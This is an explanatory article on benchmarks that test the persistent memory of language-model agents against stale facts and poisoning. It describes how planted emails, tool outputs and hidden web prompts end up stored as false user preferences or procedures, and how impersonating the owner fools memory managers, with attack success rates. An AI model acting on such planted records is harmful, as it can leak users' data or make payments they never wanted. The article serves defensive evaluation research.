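# Testing language-model agents with persistent memory under noise and attack: benchmark design and its pitfalls

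## How language-model agents use persistent memory

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out tasks by calling tools, such as those for searching an inbox, editing a calendar or making a payment. Many agents also have persistent memory, meaning that the program keeps records after a task ends and shows them to the model when a later task begins. These records let an assistant keep track of a user's preferences, the facts of a project and what worked last time. Some records will be wrong, for example because a user has moved house and the old address is still stored, a model has summarised a conversation badly, or somebody has planted a false record. Researchers test agents with bad records to learn how often they change what an agent does and which designs limit the harm.

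### A false preference

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for poisoned agent memory, starts from the case of an email that falsely says the user wants a copy of every outgoing invoice sent to a certain address. An agent without memory that reads the email while sorting the inbox may obey and leak one invoice, but the damage stops there because the agent carries nothing into the next task. An agent with memory may do nothing wrong while sorting the inbox, but its memory software then saves a line about the user's supposed invoicing preference. When the user asks the agent to bill a client three weeks later, the software retrieves that line and passes it to the model with the request. The line now looks like the user's own preference rather than a claim in a stranger's email, so the agent sends the copy.

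The invoice case is an illustration, but Yang and colleagues traced a similar run from start to finish. In its first task, the agent read a planted instruction to send a particular email, and that instruction was still at the top of the memory it received before its twentieth task. Outside the laboratory, Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to try to make visitors' assistants store a lasting preference for those companies. It counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

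The email drops out of view because the model can take into account only a limited stretch of text at one time, called the context window. A session is one task or conversation with a fresh context window. The agent keeps records outside the window in a memory store, and a trajectory is a sequence of sessions that share one store. The memory system is the software that controls what enters the store, how it is rewritten and what is retrieved. The answering model reads the retrieved records and then answers or acts. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) compares this arrangement to a computer with a small working memory and a large disk, where data must move from the disk into working memory before the processor can use it.

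*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) argues that larger context windows postpone the need for a memory store but don't remove it. Months of conversation outgrow any window, and a dietary preference from the first week may be hard to find among thousands of tokens (word fragments) about programming. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the second problem. GPT-4o answered 87% of the benchmark's questions correctly when it saw only the relevant sessions, and 61% when it read the whole history of about 115,000 tokens.

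### The cycle: write, keep, retrieve

The notation in *MemoryDojo* makes it easier to say where things go wrong. Let $M_t$ be the state of the store after session $t$, with $M_0$ empty unless the test begins with an earlier history. Before session $t$, the memory system takes the user's request $x_t$ and retrieves some records:

$$c_t = R(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The agent works on the request with $c_t$ in its context window. When it has finished, the memory system updates the store from the record of the session, $s_t$:

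$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, s_t)$$

$R$ stands for whatever search the system uses, and $U$ for any mixture of extracting, merging, rewriting and deleting. In the invoice case, the email is part of $s_1$, the false preference is part of $M_1$, and the harm comes when some later $c_t$ contains that preference. Since retrieval for session $t$ draws on $M_{t-1}$, what the agent reads in one session can return through the store in the next session at the earliest. The two equations also form a loop. If $c_t$ leads the agent to forward an invoice, the forwarding becomes part of $s_t$, and $U$ may write a second record that makes it look like established practice. Yang and colleagues kept retrieved text out of what their software wrote back to memory so that old records would not be copied into new ones. Planted content still appeared in records other than the original ones in all five memory systems they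 tested.

Memory can first fail when the agent writes to it. When Wu and colleagues tried two commercial assistants in August 2024, one of them, Coze, often failed to record facts that users mentioned only in passing. A system that stores only short facts extracted from a conversation discards most of the text, which may be useful or hostile. In *MemoryDojo*, some version of the planted text reached the store in about 61% of runs with Mem0, which works by such extraction, compared with 98% or 99% with the four other systems. Mem0's extraction step had no instruction to look for attacks, so its apparent strength may only reflect how much text it discards.

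A system can also lose correct information after storing it. ChatGPT, the other assistant in the 2024 trial, tended to overwrite crucial information as the chat went on. A system that deletes old records when new ones contradict them will remove an outdated address if it detects the contradiction, but it can also delete a true record because of a false statement.

Retrieval usually rests on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, give the standard form: the system computes an embedding $e_q$ for the query and compares it with the embedding $e_i$ of every stored record by the cosine of the angle between them,

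$$s_{q,i} = \frac{e_q \cdot e_i}{|e_q|\,|e_i|}$$

and returns the $k$ records with the highest scores, in their experiments mostly ten. The score measures closeness of meaning and carries no information about truth, date or origin. A user's old address and new address will both score high for a question about where the user lives.

A memory system can store content without ever retrieving it. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had saved the planted text word for word, but its search returns short factual statements drawn from the saved text, and those statements left out the instruction. Across their basic runs, Graphiti stored some form of the payload 98% of the time but retrieved it in only a third of later sessions. Retrieval can also return harmful content through a harmless fact. Memora follows links from a retrieved fact to the session it came from, and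 that session may be poisoned.

An agent may retrieve a record intact and still not act on it. In four of the five systems, the agent did what the attacker wanted in roughly a quarter of the later sessions in which planted content was retrieved, and with Mem0 it did so in about 14%. Agents can also fail to use honest records. GPT-4o scored 87% in *LongMemEval* when given all the evidence and nothing else, so it still got 13% of the questions wrong. A test that reports only the final answer does not show which of these steps failed.

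### What the records contain

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as preferences and policies. Experience memory holds past actions and their outcomes. Procedural memory holds sequences of steps that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. The false invoicing preference is a factual record, but the same attack could instead plant an experience ("sent the invoice with a copy to this address, client paid") or add one step to a saved billing procedure. Dash and colleagues regard procedures as the most dangerous target because the agent executes them directly, whereas a fact only informs its reasoning. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists factual, experiential and working memory. Working memory holds information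 within a single task and matters less here because it normally ends with the session.

Memory systems differ more in how they represent records than in which kinds of record they hold. The table describes four representations that recur in the literature. The last column gives the retrieval settings used in *MemoryDojo*; other studies use different ones.

| System | What a record is | What new material can do to old records | What the agent receives |
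|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | A short fact that a model extracts from the conversation | A model chooses to add, update, delete or do nothing | Up to 20 facts |
| A-MEM | A note with keywords, tags, a description and links to other notes | A model can rewrite the description, keywords and tags of neighbouring notes | 5 notes, counting linked neighbours |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and dated relations, with the raw text behind it | An old relation stays, with the date on which it ceased to hold | 10 statements of relations |
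| Letta | A core block of key facts, a message history and an archive | A model edits the core block and the archive | The whole core block, plus 5 results from each search |

Graphiti, the engine of a product called Zep, is distinguished by the dates it stores. Each relation records when a fact became true and when it stopped being true, so the system can still answer where a user lived in February after the user has moved, as *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) explains. According to *ElephantBroker* (2026), two further timestamps record when the system created the relation and when it retired it. Letta grew out of MemGPT. Unlike anything else in the table, its core block is shown to the agent in every session, whatever the request, so the agent always sees a preference stored there, whether it is useful or planted. In the traced run, the instruction that survived to the twentieth session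 was stored in a core block.

Two papers can both report on "Mem0" but test different rules for outdated records. The Mem0 design that Chhikara and colleagues published can delete a fact that new information contradicts, while the Mem0 integration in *MemoryDojo* only adds facts.

### What the older benchmarks test

Benchmarks for ordinary memory give an agent a long history and then ask questions about it. Many use an LLM judge, a language model that marks the agent's answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Counting the words the two answers share works badly because, as Chhikara and colleagues point out, a wrong answer such as "Alice is born in July" shares most of its words with the correct "Alice was born in March". The judge in *LongMemEval* agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time.

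LoCoMo, which Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024), consists of chats between pairs of simulated people. The chats average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens over as many as 32 sessions, and the tasks are question answering, event summarization and dialogue that includes images. Later studies do not all use the same conversations and questions. Chhikara and colleagues used ten conversations averaging 26,000 tokens and dropped the unanswerable questions because they had no reference answers for them.

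*LongMemEval* uses conversations between a user and an assistant. Its 500 questions test five abilities: extracting a fact, combining several sessions, reasoning about time, noticing that a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the history contains no answer. Wu and colleagues hide the relevant sessions among unrelated ones, for a total of about 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens, and choose filler that conflicts with the evidence as little as possible. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) extends the length to 10 million tokens with BEAM, a benchmark of 2,000 questions about 100 conversations, the shortest of which have 100,000 tokens. One of the ten abilities it tests is contradiction resolution, where the user has said incompatible things at widely separated points and the agent has to detect and reconcile them.

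MemoryAgentBench comes closest to addressing false records. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, feed the history to the agent piece by piece and test retrieval, learning from examples, understanding of long texts, and selective forgetting. To test forgetting, they take pairs of statements, one true and one rewritten to contradict it, place the rewritten one later, and instruct the agent to prefer later information. This rule gives each question a clear correct answer, but it also rewards agents for always believing the newest record, which is what the attacker's invoice email exploits. The area chair who recommended the paper for acceptance at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, raised another limitation, that the benchmark covers only question answering in language and no domains heavy in action or procedure.

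All four benchmarks use errors and changes in the history to test recall and updating. None includes a record planted to steer the agent, and each test ends once the agent answers, so a bad record cannot cause an action or produce another bad record in a later session.

Security benchmarks include an attacker but do not test later sessions. They test prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads while using a tool contains instructions from a third party. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions into 1,054 cases. Each case assumes that the agent has already called the right tool and gives it a response containing the attacker's instruction. The test covers the agent's next step and, for data theft, whether the agent then sends off the data it has found. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the agent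 work through whole tasks in four simulated settings (office, Slack, travel and banking), with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Ordinary code checks the agent's output and the state of the environment to decide whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided an LLM judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge as well.

Both benchmarks score an attack within the task in which the agent reads the hostile text. This is reasonable for ordinary prompt injection, which works only when that text is in the context window. But memory poisoning, which plants content in the store to steer later behaviour, needs only one successful write, as Dash and colleagues stress.

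In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues combine the two traditions by chaining AgentDojo tasks into trajectories with a shared memory store and putting LongMemEval conversations before some of them. In their basic runs with GPT-5.6-Luna, agents obeyed the planted text in the session where they read it in 21% to 25% of runs across all five memory systems. In later sessions, agents carried out the attacker's aim 21% of the time with A-MEM and 8% with Graphiti. When an optimiser had revised the payloads for each system, attacks on Letta succeeded 26% of the time in the session of the attack and 46% in later sessions.

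## What it means for a memory to be robust

Suppose a user tells an assistant in June that they have moved from Tokyo to Seoul, and in July the assistant reads the email with the false invoicing preference. Both messages call for a change to the store, but the memory system should make only the first, so it can't treat all inputs alike. If it writes everything it receives, it will store the false preference, and if it never changes the store, it will keep Tokyo as the user's home.

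A system with no judgement can still pass a test that covers only one of the two problems. In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) tried a plain store that keeps every version of every fact, numbered in order of arrival. They used the conflict test in MemoryAgentBench, where the later of two contradictory statements is always correct. A small model reading this store answered 90% to 94% of the single-step questions correctly, about as well as with Qin and Lu's own, more elaborate memory (88% to 95%). *TEPA* (2026) reports a similar tie, on the shortest version of the test, between its own method and a store that replaces each old value with the newest one. But in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) flooded a store with false values, and the simple baselines ended up with the attacker's value every time.

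*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of poisoned memories, includes a control that refuses every new record, good or bad. The control blocked all the attacks, and agents gave the response the attacker wanted in only 3.7% of cases, compared with 63% with no defence and 11% with the best defence in the main experiment. Gao and colleagues then removed a fact that the task needed from the initial history and supplied it later as a legitimate update. The control refused that update too, and accuracy was 2.2%.

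Testing a defence on ordinary conversations may not reveal whether it wrongly rejects changes. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four poisoning defences on LoCoMo conversations without attacks and detected no loss of accuracy from any of them. But LoCoMo rarely contains conflicting evidence, so a defence would have few chances to make this mistake. On three of its conversations, Singh found that a store that always accepts the latest statement did no worse than one that weighs the evidence.

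### Three kinds of input

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*, put both problems into one definition. They study the memory manager, the language model inside a memory system that decides what to write and which of the retrieved records to pass to the answering model. They sort everything the agent receives into three categories, which the manager does not see:

- An input is **outdated** if its speaker reports a change to a stored fact about themselves. The name refers to the stored record, which the new report makes outdated. The report can be explicit ("I moved to Seoul") or implied ("our running club disbanded").
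- An input is **poisoning** if it carries an attack, meaning false information that a later task needs or an instruction about how to act later. The attacker cannot edit the store but controls text that the user did not write, such as web pages, tool outputs and pasted passages. Each attack is fixed in advance and does not adapt to the manager.
- Every other input is **standard**.

What the manager should store depends on the category of the input. When a fact changes, the manager should store the new value and rewrite the old record to begin with "Until" and the date of the change, since a later question may be about the past. It should keep only the parts of a poisoning input that do not belong to the attack, such as a true statement on a web page that also contains a planted instruction. It should store whatever the agent may need later from a standard input.

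Later inputs show whether the manager made these writes. If the user asks in August for a restaurant near home, the answer depends on the move in June, so the result counts towards the outdated category.

### Checking the records as well as the answer

Accuracy on those later inputs shows only whether the answer was right. Zhao and colleagues therefore use evidence-conditioned accuracy (ECA). A record is evidence for a question if the answer needs its information. Let $C$ be the set of evidence records in the store, provided that none of them is outdated or poisoned and that together they hold everything the answer needs. Let $S$ be the set of records the manager selects for the answering model. Then

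$$\text{ECA} = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[C \subseteq S]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. If the store has no complete and clean set of evidence, the second factor is 0 whatever the manager selects. If the question needs no stored information, $C$ is empty and only the answer counts. The ECA of a category is the mean over its scored inputs. The idea comes from fact-checking: *FEVER* (2018), a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia, already counted a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" as correct only if the system also returned the right evidence.

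For example, the user who moved to Seoul might ask in January how many hours their home is ahead of London. Tokyo and Seoul share a time zone, so the right answer is nine hours for either city.

| Records in the store | Selected | Answer | Answer correct | $C \subseteq S$ | ECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lives in Tokyo" | The Tokyo record | 9 hours | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Until June, lived in Tokyo" and "Lives in Seoul" | The Tokyo record | 9 hours | 1 | 0 | 0 |
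| The same two | The Seoul record | 9 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same two | The Seoul record | 8 hours | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the manager missed the move, and the answer is right by luck. It is scored as fully correct on accuracy, but the same store will lead to a wrong answer when the user asks about tomorrow's weather.

### Comparing managers

Zhao and colleagues rank one manager above another in robustness only if it scores at least as high on ECA in all three categories and higher in at least one. A gain in one category therefore cannot hide a loss in another. The rule leaves many pairs unranked. If one manager follows changes better and another keeps out more attacks, neither counts as more robust. Averaging the scores would rank every pair, but it would require deciding how many missed changes of address are as bad as one stored attack.

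Each category has its own test set, in which each row is one scored input. The standard set has 866 rows from three LoCoMo conversations, but 407 of them ask about changes, so they are not standard by the definition above. The outdated set has 597 rows based on STALE, a benchmark of changed facts. The poisoning set has 47 attacked rows, which each mix five false passages on a general-knowledge question with genuine search results. Every manager ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and a larger fixed model answered from at most eight selected records.

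The comparison included five managers: one that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned, an untuned one (the same small model with prompts only), Mem0, A-MEM and A-MemGuard. A-MemGuard is a poisoning defence that stores every turn and later drops retrieved records that look unsafe or inconsistent with the rest. The table gives ECA in per cent.

| Manager | Standard | Outdated | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
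| Untuned | 40.6 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Mem0 | 42.4 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| A-MEM | 50.3 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| A-MemGuard | 33.3 | at most 11.2 | 21.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 57.3 | 28.5 | 34.0 |

Accuracy can be much higher than ECA. Mem0 answered 48.6% of the outdated rows correctly, well above the untuned manager's 31.5%, but its ECA on those rows was only 7.0%. A-MEM answered 66.0% of the attacked rows correctly with an ECA of zero. It never deletes a note, and the selected records included a poisoned one in every attacked row.

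None of the three existing systems is more robust than the untuned manager. A-MemGuard quadruples ECA on poisoning but loses seven points on standard inputs, probably because it also drops valid records that look odd. A-MEM beats the untuned manager in two categories and loses in the third, so neither ranks above the other, although A-MEM's average across the three is higher (20.5 to 18.2). A-MEM also beats Mem0 in two categories, and only Mem0's 2.1% on poisoning, a single row out of 47, prevents a ranking.

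The fine-tuned manager is the only one that improves on the untuned manager in all three categories. To train it, Zhao and colleagues took 41 turns of one LoCoMo conversation, inserted changes, attacks and harmless turns, and showed the model the correct write and selection each time. They also added episodes in which the search results contained false passages. Each problem needed its own training examples. Without the rows on changes, outdated ECA fell to 12.7%, and without the rows on attacks, the manager selected poisoned records about as often as before training.

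Much of the weakness remains after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned manager selected a poisoned record in 59.6% of attacked rows, down from 92.2%. Zhao and colleagues call this share the attack success rate, a label that other papers use for other quantities. The share averaged 50.4% over three training runs, and it was 19.1% and 40.4% when two other small models replaced Qwen3-4B.

The same procedure produced the training data and these test sets, which favours the fine-tuned manager. Zhao and colleagues therefore also ran eight existing benchmarks, five of which were not used in training. With Qwen3-4B, ECA rose on all eight, for example from 36.7% to 61.7% on LongMemEval. With the two other models, ECA fell sharply on the conflict test in MemoryAgentBench, from 66.0% to 28.0% and from 47.3% to 18.0%. In that test, a later fact replaces an earlier one without anyone reporting a change, so the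 test falls outside their definition of the outdated category.

### Hard cases for the definition

If the manager selects both the true record and a planted one that contradicts it, and the answering model still gives the right answer, the formula gives full credit, because $S$ must contain $C$ but may also contain other records. The paper's abstract seems stricter, since it requires selected evidence to be "free of attacks". The results are consistent with the stricter reading but don't prove it. In all of Zhao and colleagues' figures for the 47 attacked rows, ECA and the share of rows with a poisoned record selected never add up to more than 100%.

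One can argue for giving A-MEM credit, since its accuracy on attacked rows is 66.0%, well above the fine-tuned manager's roughly 43% (based on the paper's averages). A user who saw only the answers would prefer A-MEM. But it was the answering model that resisted the attacks, and other set-ups do worse. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plain false statements amounting to 1.2% of a memory store and left the genuine evidence in place, and accuracy on LongMemEval questions fell from 85% to 30%.

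A stricter option is to list both the records a system must return and those it must not, as *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) does. Zhao and colleagues get much of the same information by reporting both ECA and the share of rows in which a poisoned record was selected.

Suppose a friend writes that Caroline has moved to Lyon. Under the rules of Zhao and colleagues, Caroline's record should stay as it is, because she did not report the move herself. If the friend is right, the memory is now wrong about where she lives, but the test still counts it as correct.

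There is a good reason for the rule. A false statement can look exactly like a true one, and a four-stage filter that Karunanidhi tested rejected none of 360 false statements. A system therefore has to rely on where a statement came from, which is a poor guide to truth. When Karunanidhi marked the genuine evidence as coming from an untrusted source and ranked such records down strongly enough to blunt an attack, accuracy fell from 86% to 4% with no attacker present.

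Trusting only the owner's words fails when somebody imitates the owner. Zhao and colleagues took 78 changes and delivered each one either in the owner's turn or through a tool output or another person's message written in the owner's voice. Fine-tuning the memory manager made it better at following real changes but also easier to fool. After genuine reports, agents with the fine-tuned manager answered with the new value 70.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for agents with the untuned one. In attacked episodes, the fine-tuned manager selected the impersonator's record 75.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the untuned one.

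When a statement suggests a change without establishing it, the best response is sometimes to keep the old record and attach the statement as pending evidence, as Chen and Le (2026) recommend in *Suggested Is Not Superseded*. Of 179 pairs of statements that STALE marks as changed, only 72 met their standard for an established change. Part of the difference follows from their definition, which requires both statements to be about the same attribute, but 30 of the 89 pairs that met this requirement still fell short. The outdated set of Zhao and colleagues is based on STALE, so a memory manager may lose points on it for treating a suggested change as pending.

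Leaving a conflict unresolved until more evidence arrives can work. Qin and Lu gave agents two incompatible reports of an object's location, then a check that resolved the conflict. After the check, agents answered correctly 97.9% of the time with Qin and Lu's memory, which marks such conflicts, and 57.1% of the time with a store that kept the reports without marking them.

In Qin and Lu's example of a retracted statement, a user says that a client's budget has gone up from $30,000 to $50,000, then says a week later that the second figure was an error. The budget never changed, so the record "Until last week, $50,000" would be false, and the correct current value is $30,000. The three categories don't treat retractions separately, but Qin and Lu use different marks for values that a newer one has replaced, values that were wrong and values that the user has withdrawn.

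They tested retractions that named the wrong value without repeating the original one. Their system recovered the original every time it had recorded the mistaken update, but never when they made it delete old values. Graphiti keeps old values but also recovered none, because it has no operation for reinstating them. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) proves a related limit. If a store either holds a record or doesn't, and retrieval ignores the record's status, the system cannot serve both "what is true now?" and "what did the user retract?". With an equal mix of the two questions, its error rate is one half. A test of retraction should therefore include both questions.

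### When the right records are too much to ask

ECA can give an agent zero even when its memory supplied enough information for the task. If a user mentions a peanut allergy in two sessions, either record is enough to plan a meal. Zhao and colleagues' scoring rules require the manager to select every evidence record in the store, so if the answer key lists both, a manager that selects only one fails. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later fact-checking benchmark, avoids this by accepting any one complete set of evidence. *KILT* (2020), which covers several knowledge tasks, does the same with sets of source pages. Both approaches still require someone to list the acceptable sets, and *FEVER* acknowledges that a complete list is not feasible. A long chat history that mentions the same fact many times in passing has the same problem.

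A capable model may also be able to answer the questions in the poisoning set from general knowledge, without any records. If the manager selects no records and the model answers correctly, ECA is zero even though no harm was done. This objection is much weaker for private facts such as the user's address, which the model has no other sound way of knowing.

The treatment of old records is also debatable. A store that keeps both addresses with their dates contains enough information to answer "Where did I live in May?". But Zhao and colleagues count the old record as outdated until the manager rewrites it, so even a correct answer scores zero. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) allows old and new entries to coexist, but requires queries to return the latest value as current and earlier values only on request. That standard is reasonable for honest updates, though on its own it would also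 pass a store whose latest value came from an attacker.

The stricter treatment has some experimental support. Qin and Lu changed the recorded location of an object several times, then asked the agent where it was. When the agent had to work out the answer from numbered records, accuracy fell from 98% after two changes to 64% after eight. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the memory system determined the current location as it stored each change. A test that changed each fact only once would have missed most of this difference.

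ECA can also rise mainly because the evidence improves, while users get few additional correct answers. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) examined such a case on *FEVEROUS*, where a newer source of evidence raised the joint score by 9.6 points but accuracy by only 2.0. Replacing only the evidence and keeping every answer the same accounted for 7.9 of the 9.6 points. On Zhao and colleagues' outdated set, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 11.7 points and ECA by 19.5, so users would notice a smaller improvement than ECA suggests. The share of correct answers that rested on the right records rose from 29% to 66%.

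## Building the interaction history and the answer key

To calculate ECA, Zhao and colleagues needed an answer key showing which facts were current at each point in a history and which records held them. A tester can produce this key in two ways. One is to write or collect conversations first and then draw questions and answers from them. The other is to decide on the facts first, have a model write conversations that mention them, and derive the questions from the same list.

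LoCoMo mixes the two approaches. Maharana and colleagues began with personas and graphs of dated events, had language models write chats from them, and had annotators edit the chats to fit the graphs. But Spencer (2026) points out in *Ground Truth First* that the questions and answers came from the finished chats. Whoever writes an answer this way has to find the right passage among hundreds of turns, note who said it, and turn phrases such as "last Saturday" into dates.

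### Errors in LoCoMo's answer key

LoCoMo's ten public conversations come with 1,986 questions. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), an analysis of memory benchmarks, counted 446 unanswerable questions, 444 of which have an empty reference answer. Studies such as *ContextFact* (2026) score only the other 1,540. Of those, 841 ask for a single fact, 321 concern dates or the order of events, 282 combine several facts, and 96 also need background knowledge.

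Penfield Labs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, checked the 1,540 reference answers and found 99 (6.4%) wrong. Some contain facts that are not in the conversation. One reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the chat has only "this beauty" and a photo captioned "a red sports car". The model appeared only in a stock-photo search string that no memory system receives. Other answers have the wrong date. When a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, the key gives a Sunday, so a system that works out the date correctly loses the point. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

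A separate review found nearly the same error rate. For *LazyMem* (2026), which proposes a memory method, three annotators checked 314 LoCoMo questions and found 19 wrong reference answers (6.1%), again with wrong people, wrong dates and unsupported claims about time. An earlier study that Penfield Labs cites found an average error rate of 3.3% across ten well-known machine-learning test sets.

Penfield Labs estimates that a perfect system would score about 93.6%. That assumes the judge rejects the true answer on all 99 questions where the answer key is wrong, which a lenient judge may not do. The effect on comparisons between systems is harder to estimate. Every system faces the same 99 errors, so much of their effect is on absolute scores, but they can also favour the worse system. A system that confuses speakers in the same way as the key will gain points over one that tracks them accurately.

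In its audit, Penfield Labs also tested the judge by writing a deliberately wrong answer on the right topic for each of the 1,540 questions. GPT-4o-mini, using the prompts from published evaluations, accepted 62.81% of them. It rejected about 89% of answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date. The answers it accepted were mostly vague, identifying the topic but leaving out every detail. A system that retrieves the right conversation but not the fact in it might well give such answers.

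*LazyMem* found the opposite problem in answers from working systems. Its annotators reviewed all 3,768 verdicts that their judge gave on LoCoMo answers from 12 methods and overturned 294, 293 of them because the judge had rejected a correct answer. Both results can hold if working systems rarely give answers as empty as those in the audit. The 63% therefore measures how easily an evasive answer can pass, not the share of wrong answers that pass in published scores.

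Penfield Labs published all 99 errors with scripts to reproduce the audit. Maharana and colleagues do not appear to have replied, and Spencer mentions a matching complaint that was still open on the benchmark's code repository. *ContextFact*, from November 2026, still uses all 1,540 questions for scoring, and an extension called LoCoMo-Plus reused them unchanged.

### Starting from the facts

Spencer reverses the order by starting with a fixed set of facts and generating a long-term user's chats and emails from them. Earlier projects had generated document collections and security logs the same way. To illustrate the steps, suppose that the fictional user is Orla Venn, who sings in a choir that moves to a new venue.

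The first step is an ordinary program that draws up a timeline of facts. Given the same seed, a number that fixes its random choices, it produces the same timeline again. It labels each fact with a validity interval (the dates between which the fact is true), a volatility class and a source channel. The five volatility classes run from permanent facts, such as an allergy, to ephemeral ones. The channel is either chat or email, and the program distinguishes mail that the user sent from mail that the user received, because other people write the received mail and may lie in it. For Orla, the program might produce this:

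| | First fact | Second fact |
|---|---|---|
| Choir's venue | Tamsin Hall | Corrow Road School |
| True | 5 January to 13 May | From 14 May |
| Volatility | Slow-changing | Slow-changing |
| Orla mentions it | In chat, 2 April | In chat, 20 May |

The tester can check whether the memory system stored each fact under the expected volatility class. In one of Spencer's runs, a memory system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, then replaced that entry with one for a passing cold. Only 120 of the 161 facts that Spencer checked were in the expected class.

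Next, a language model called the renderer turns each event into a chat session or an email, using a list of facts that the text must contain. Spencer used Amazon's Nova Pro as the renderer and Claude models as the answering model and the judge, so that no model family answered or marked questions about a history it had written. For Wednesday, 20 May, the renderer might have Orla write, "We've been at Corrow Road School since last Thursday, while they fix the roof at Tamsin Hall."

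A verifier then checks the text for each planted fact. If one is missing, the renderer tries again, and after several failures the text stays in the corpus with a warning attached. The check matters because facts-first generation can repeat the Ferrari error. A fact can appear in the script, as the car's model appeared in the search string, but be missing from the text that the agent reads.

The questions come from templates that a program fills in from the script, so nobody has to interpret the conversation to find the answer. "Last Thursday" cannot turn into the wrong date in the key, since the date existed before the phrase did. The program does have to keep two kinds of date apart, though. Suppose that a fact is true from day $a$ to day $b$ and that the history first mentions it on day $m$. If the user asks on day $d$ how things stood on day $e$, the fact can serve as the answer only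 if

$$a \le e \le b \quad \text{and} \quad m \le d$$

Applied to Orla's choir, the rule gives these answers:

| Asked on | Question | Answer in the key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May | Where does my choir rehearse? | Tamsin Hall |
| 17 May | Where does my choir rehearse? | None: drop the question |
| 1 June | Where does my choir rehearse? | Corrow Road School |
| 1 June | Where did my choir rehearse in April? | Tamsin Hall |
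| 1 June | What time does rehearsal start? | The agent should say that it does not know |

On 17 May the choir has already moved, but Orla does not mention it until three days later. An agent that answers "Tamsin Hall" has made no mistake, but a key based only on validity intervals would mark it wrong. The question about April is included because a store that overwrites each old value with the newest one would otherwise pass every test in the table.

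Spencer's corpus has 14 users with short histories and 275 questions, and six users with nine-week histories and 108 questions. For those six, it includes dated questions after three, six and nine weeks, so researchers can compare memory systems as a history grows.

A tester can also compare the script, which lists every fact, with what a memory system stored. Spencer had a model mark each scripted fact in 66 stored memories as correct, distorted or absent. When the fact behind a question was distorted or absent, agents got the question wrong 24.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% when the fact was stored correctly. This doesn't show that the bad records caused the wrong answers, since a complicated fact may be hard both to store and to use. The same model marked the stored facts and judged the answers, so its errors may have made the link look stronger than it is. Still, the comparison took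 little extra work once the script existed, whereas for LoCoMo somebody would first have to list the facts in each conversation.

### Checking that the history supports the answers

A question can be unfair even when the script is correct, because the text may convey the fact badly. Spencer therefore gave a model the complete history and had it answer each generated question. The usual judge marked the answers, and Spencer dropped the five questions that the model failed, leaving 215 of the original 220.

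In all five failures, the only evidence for the fact was something another person had written, such as an email from a relative, and the model declined to state it as true. These answers counted as wrong because the fact was true in the script. But the same caution would protect a user from the false invoicing preference, which also arrived in someone else's email. If the answer key accepts only answers that state the relative's news as fact, it rewards agents for believing any email they receive.

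Dropping the five questions keeps the answer key clean, but the remaining questions are a weaker test of whether an agent can use honest information from other people. An agent that distrusts all received mail may then look safe without being very useful. Spencer acknowledges this and recommends reading any security result together with recall of harmless third-party information. A tester could also keep questions like the five in a separate group and accept an answer that names its source, such as "your aunt wrote that the party has moved to Sunday".

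The result of an open-book check also depends on the model used. If LongMemEval had kept only the questions that GPT-4o could answer from the relevant sessions, it would have lost about an eighth of them, many of which may have been sound but difficult. The five failures in Spencer's corpus show that it is safer to have a person look at each failure before removing the question. For dated questions, the model should see only the text up to the date of the question. Otherwise it could answer Orla's question of 17 May from the chat of 20 May.

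Neither check reliably catches facts that the renderer makes up. Suppose the renderer adds roof repairs that aren't in Orla's script. The verifier looks only for planted facts, so it finds Corrow Road School and passes the text. But the repairs suggest that the choir will go back to Tamsin Hall once the roof is finished. If Orla asks in September where the choir rehearses, the key still gives Corrow Road School, while a careful agent might say it is no longer sure. A model with the whole history in view would probably give the expected answer, so the other check wouldn't remove the question.

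Spencer's open-book check exposed one case of invented content, but Spencer describes it as only a partial safeguard. A fuller audit would look both for scripted facts missing from the text and for statements in the text with no basis in the script. Spencer leaves the search for unsupported statements to future work. Until someone does it, the error rate of a facts-first key remains unknown and can't be properly compared with LoCoMo's 6.4%.

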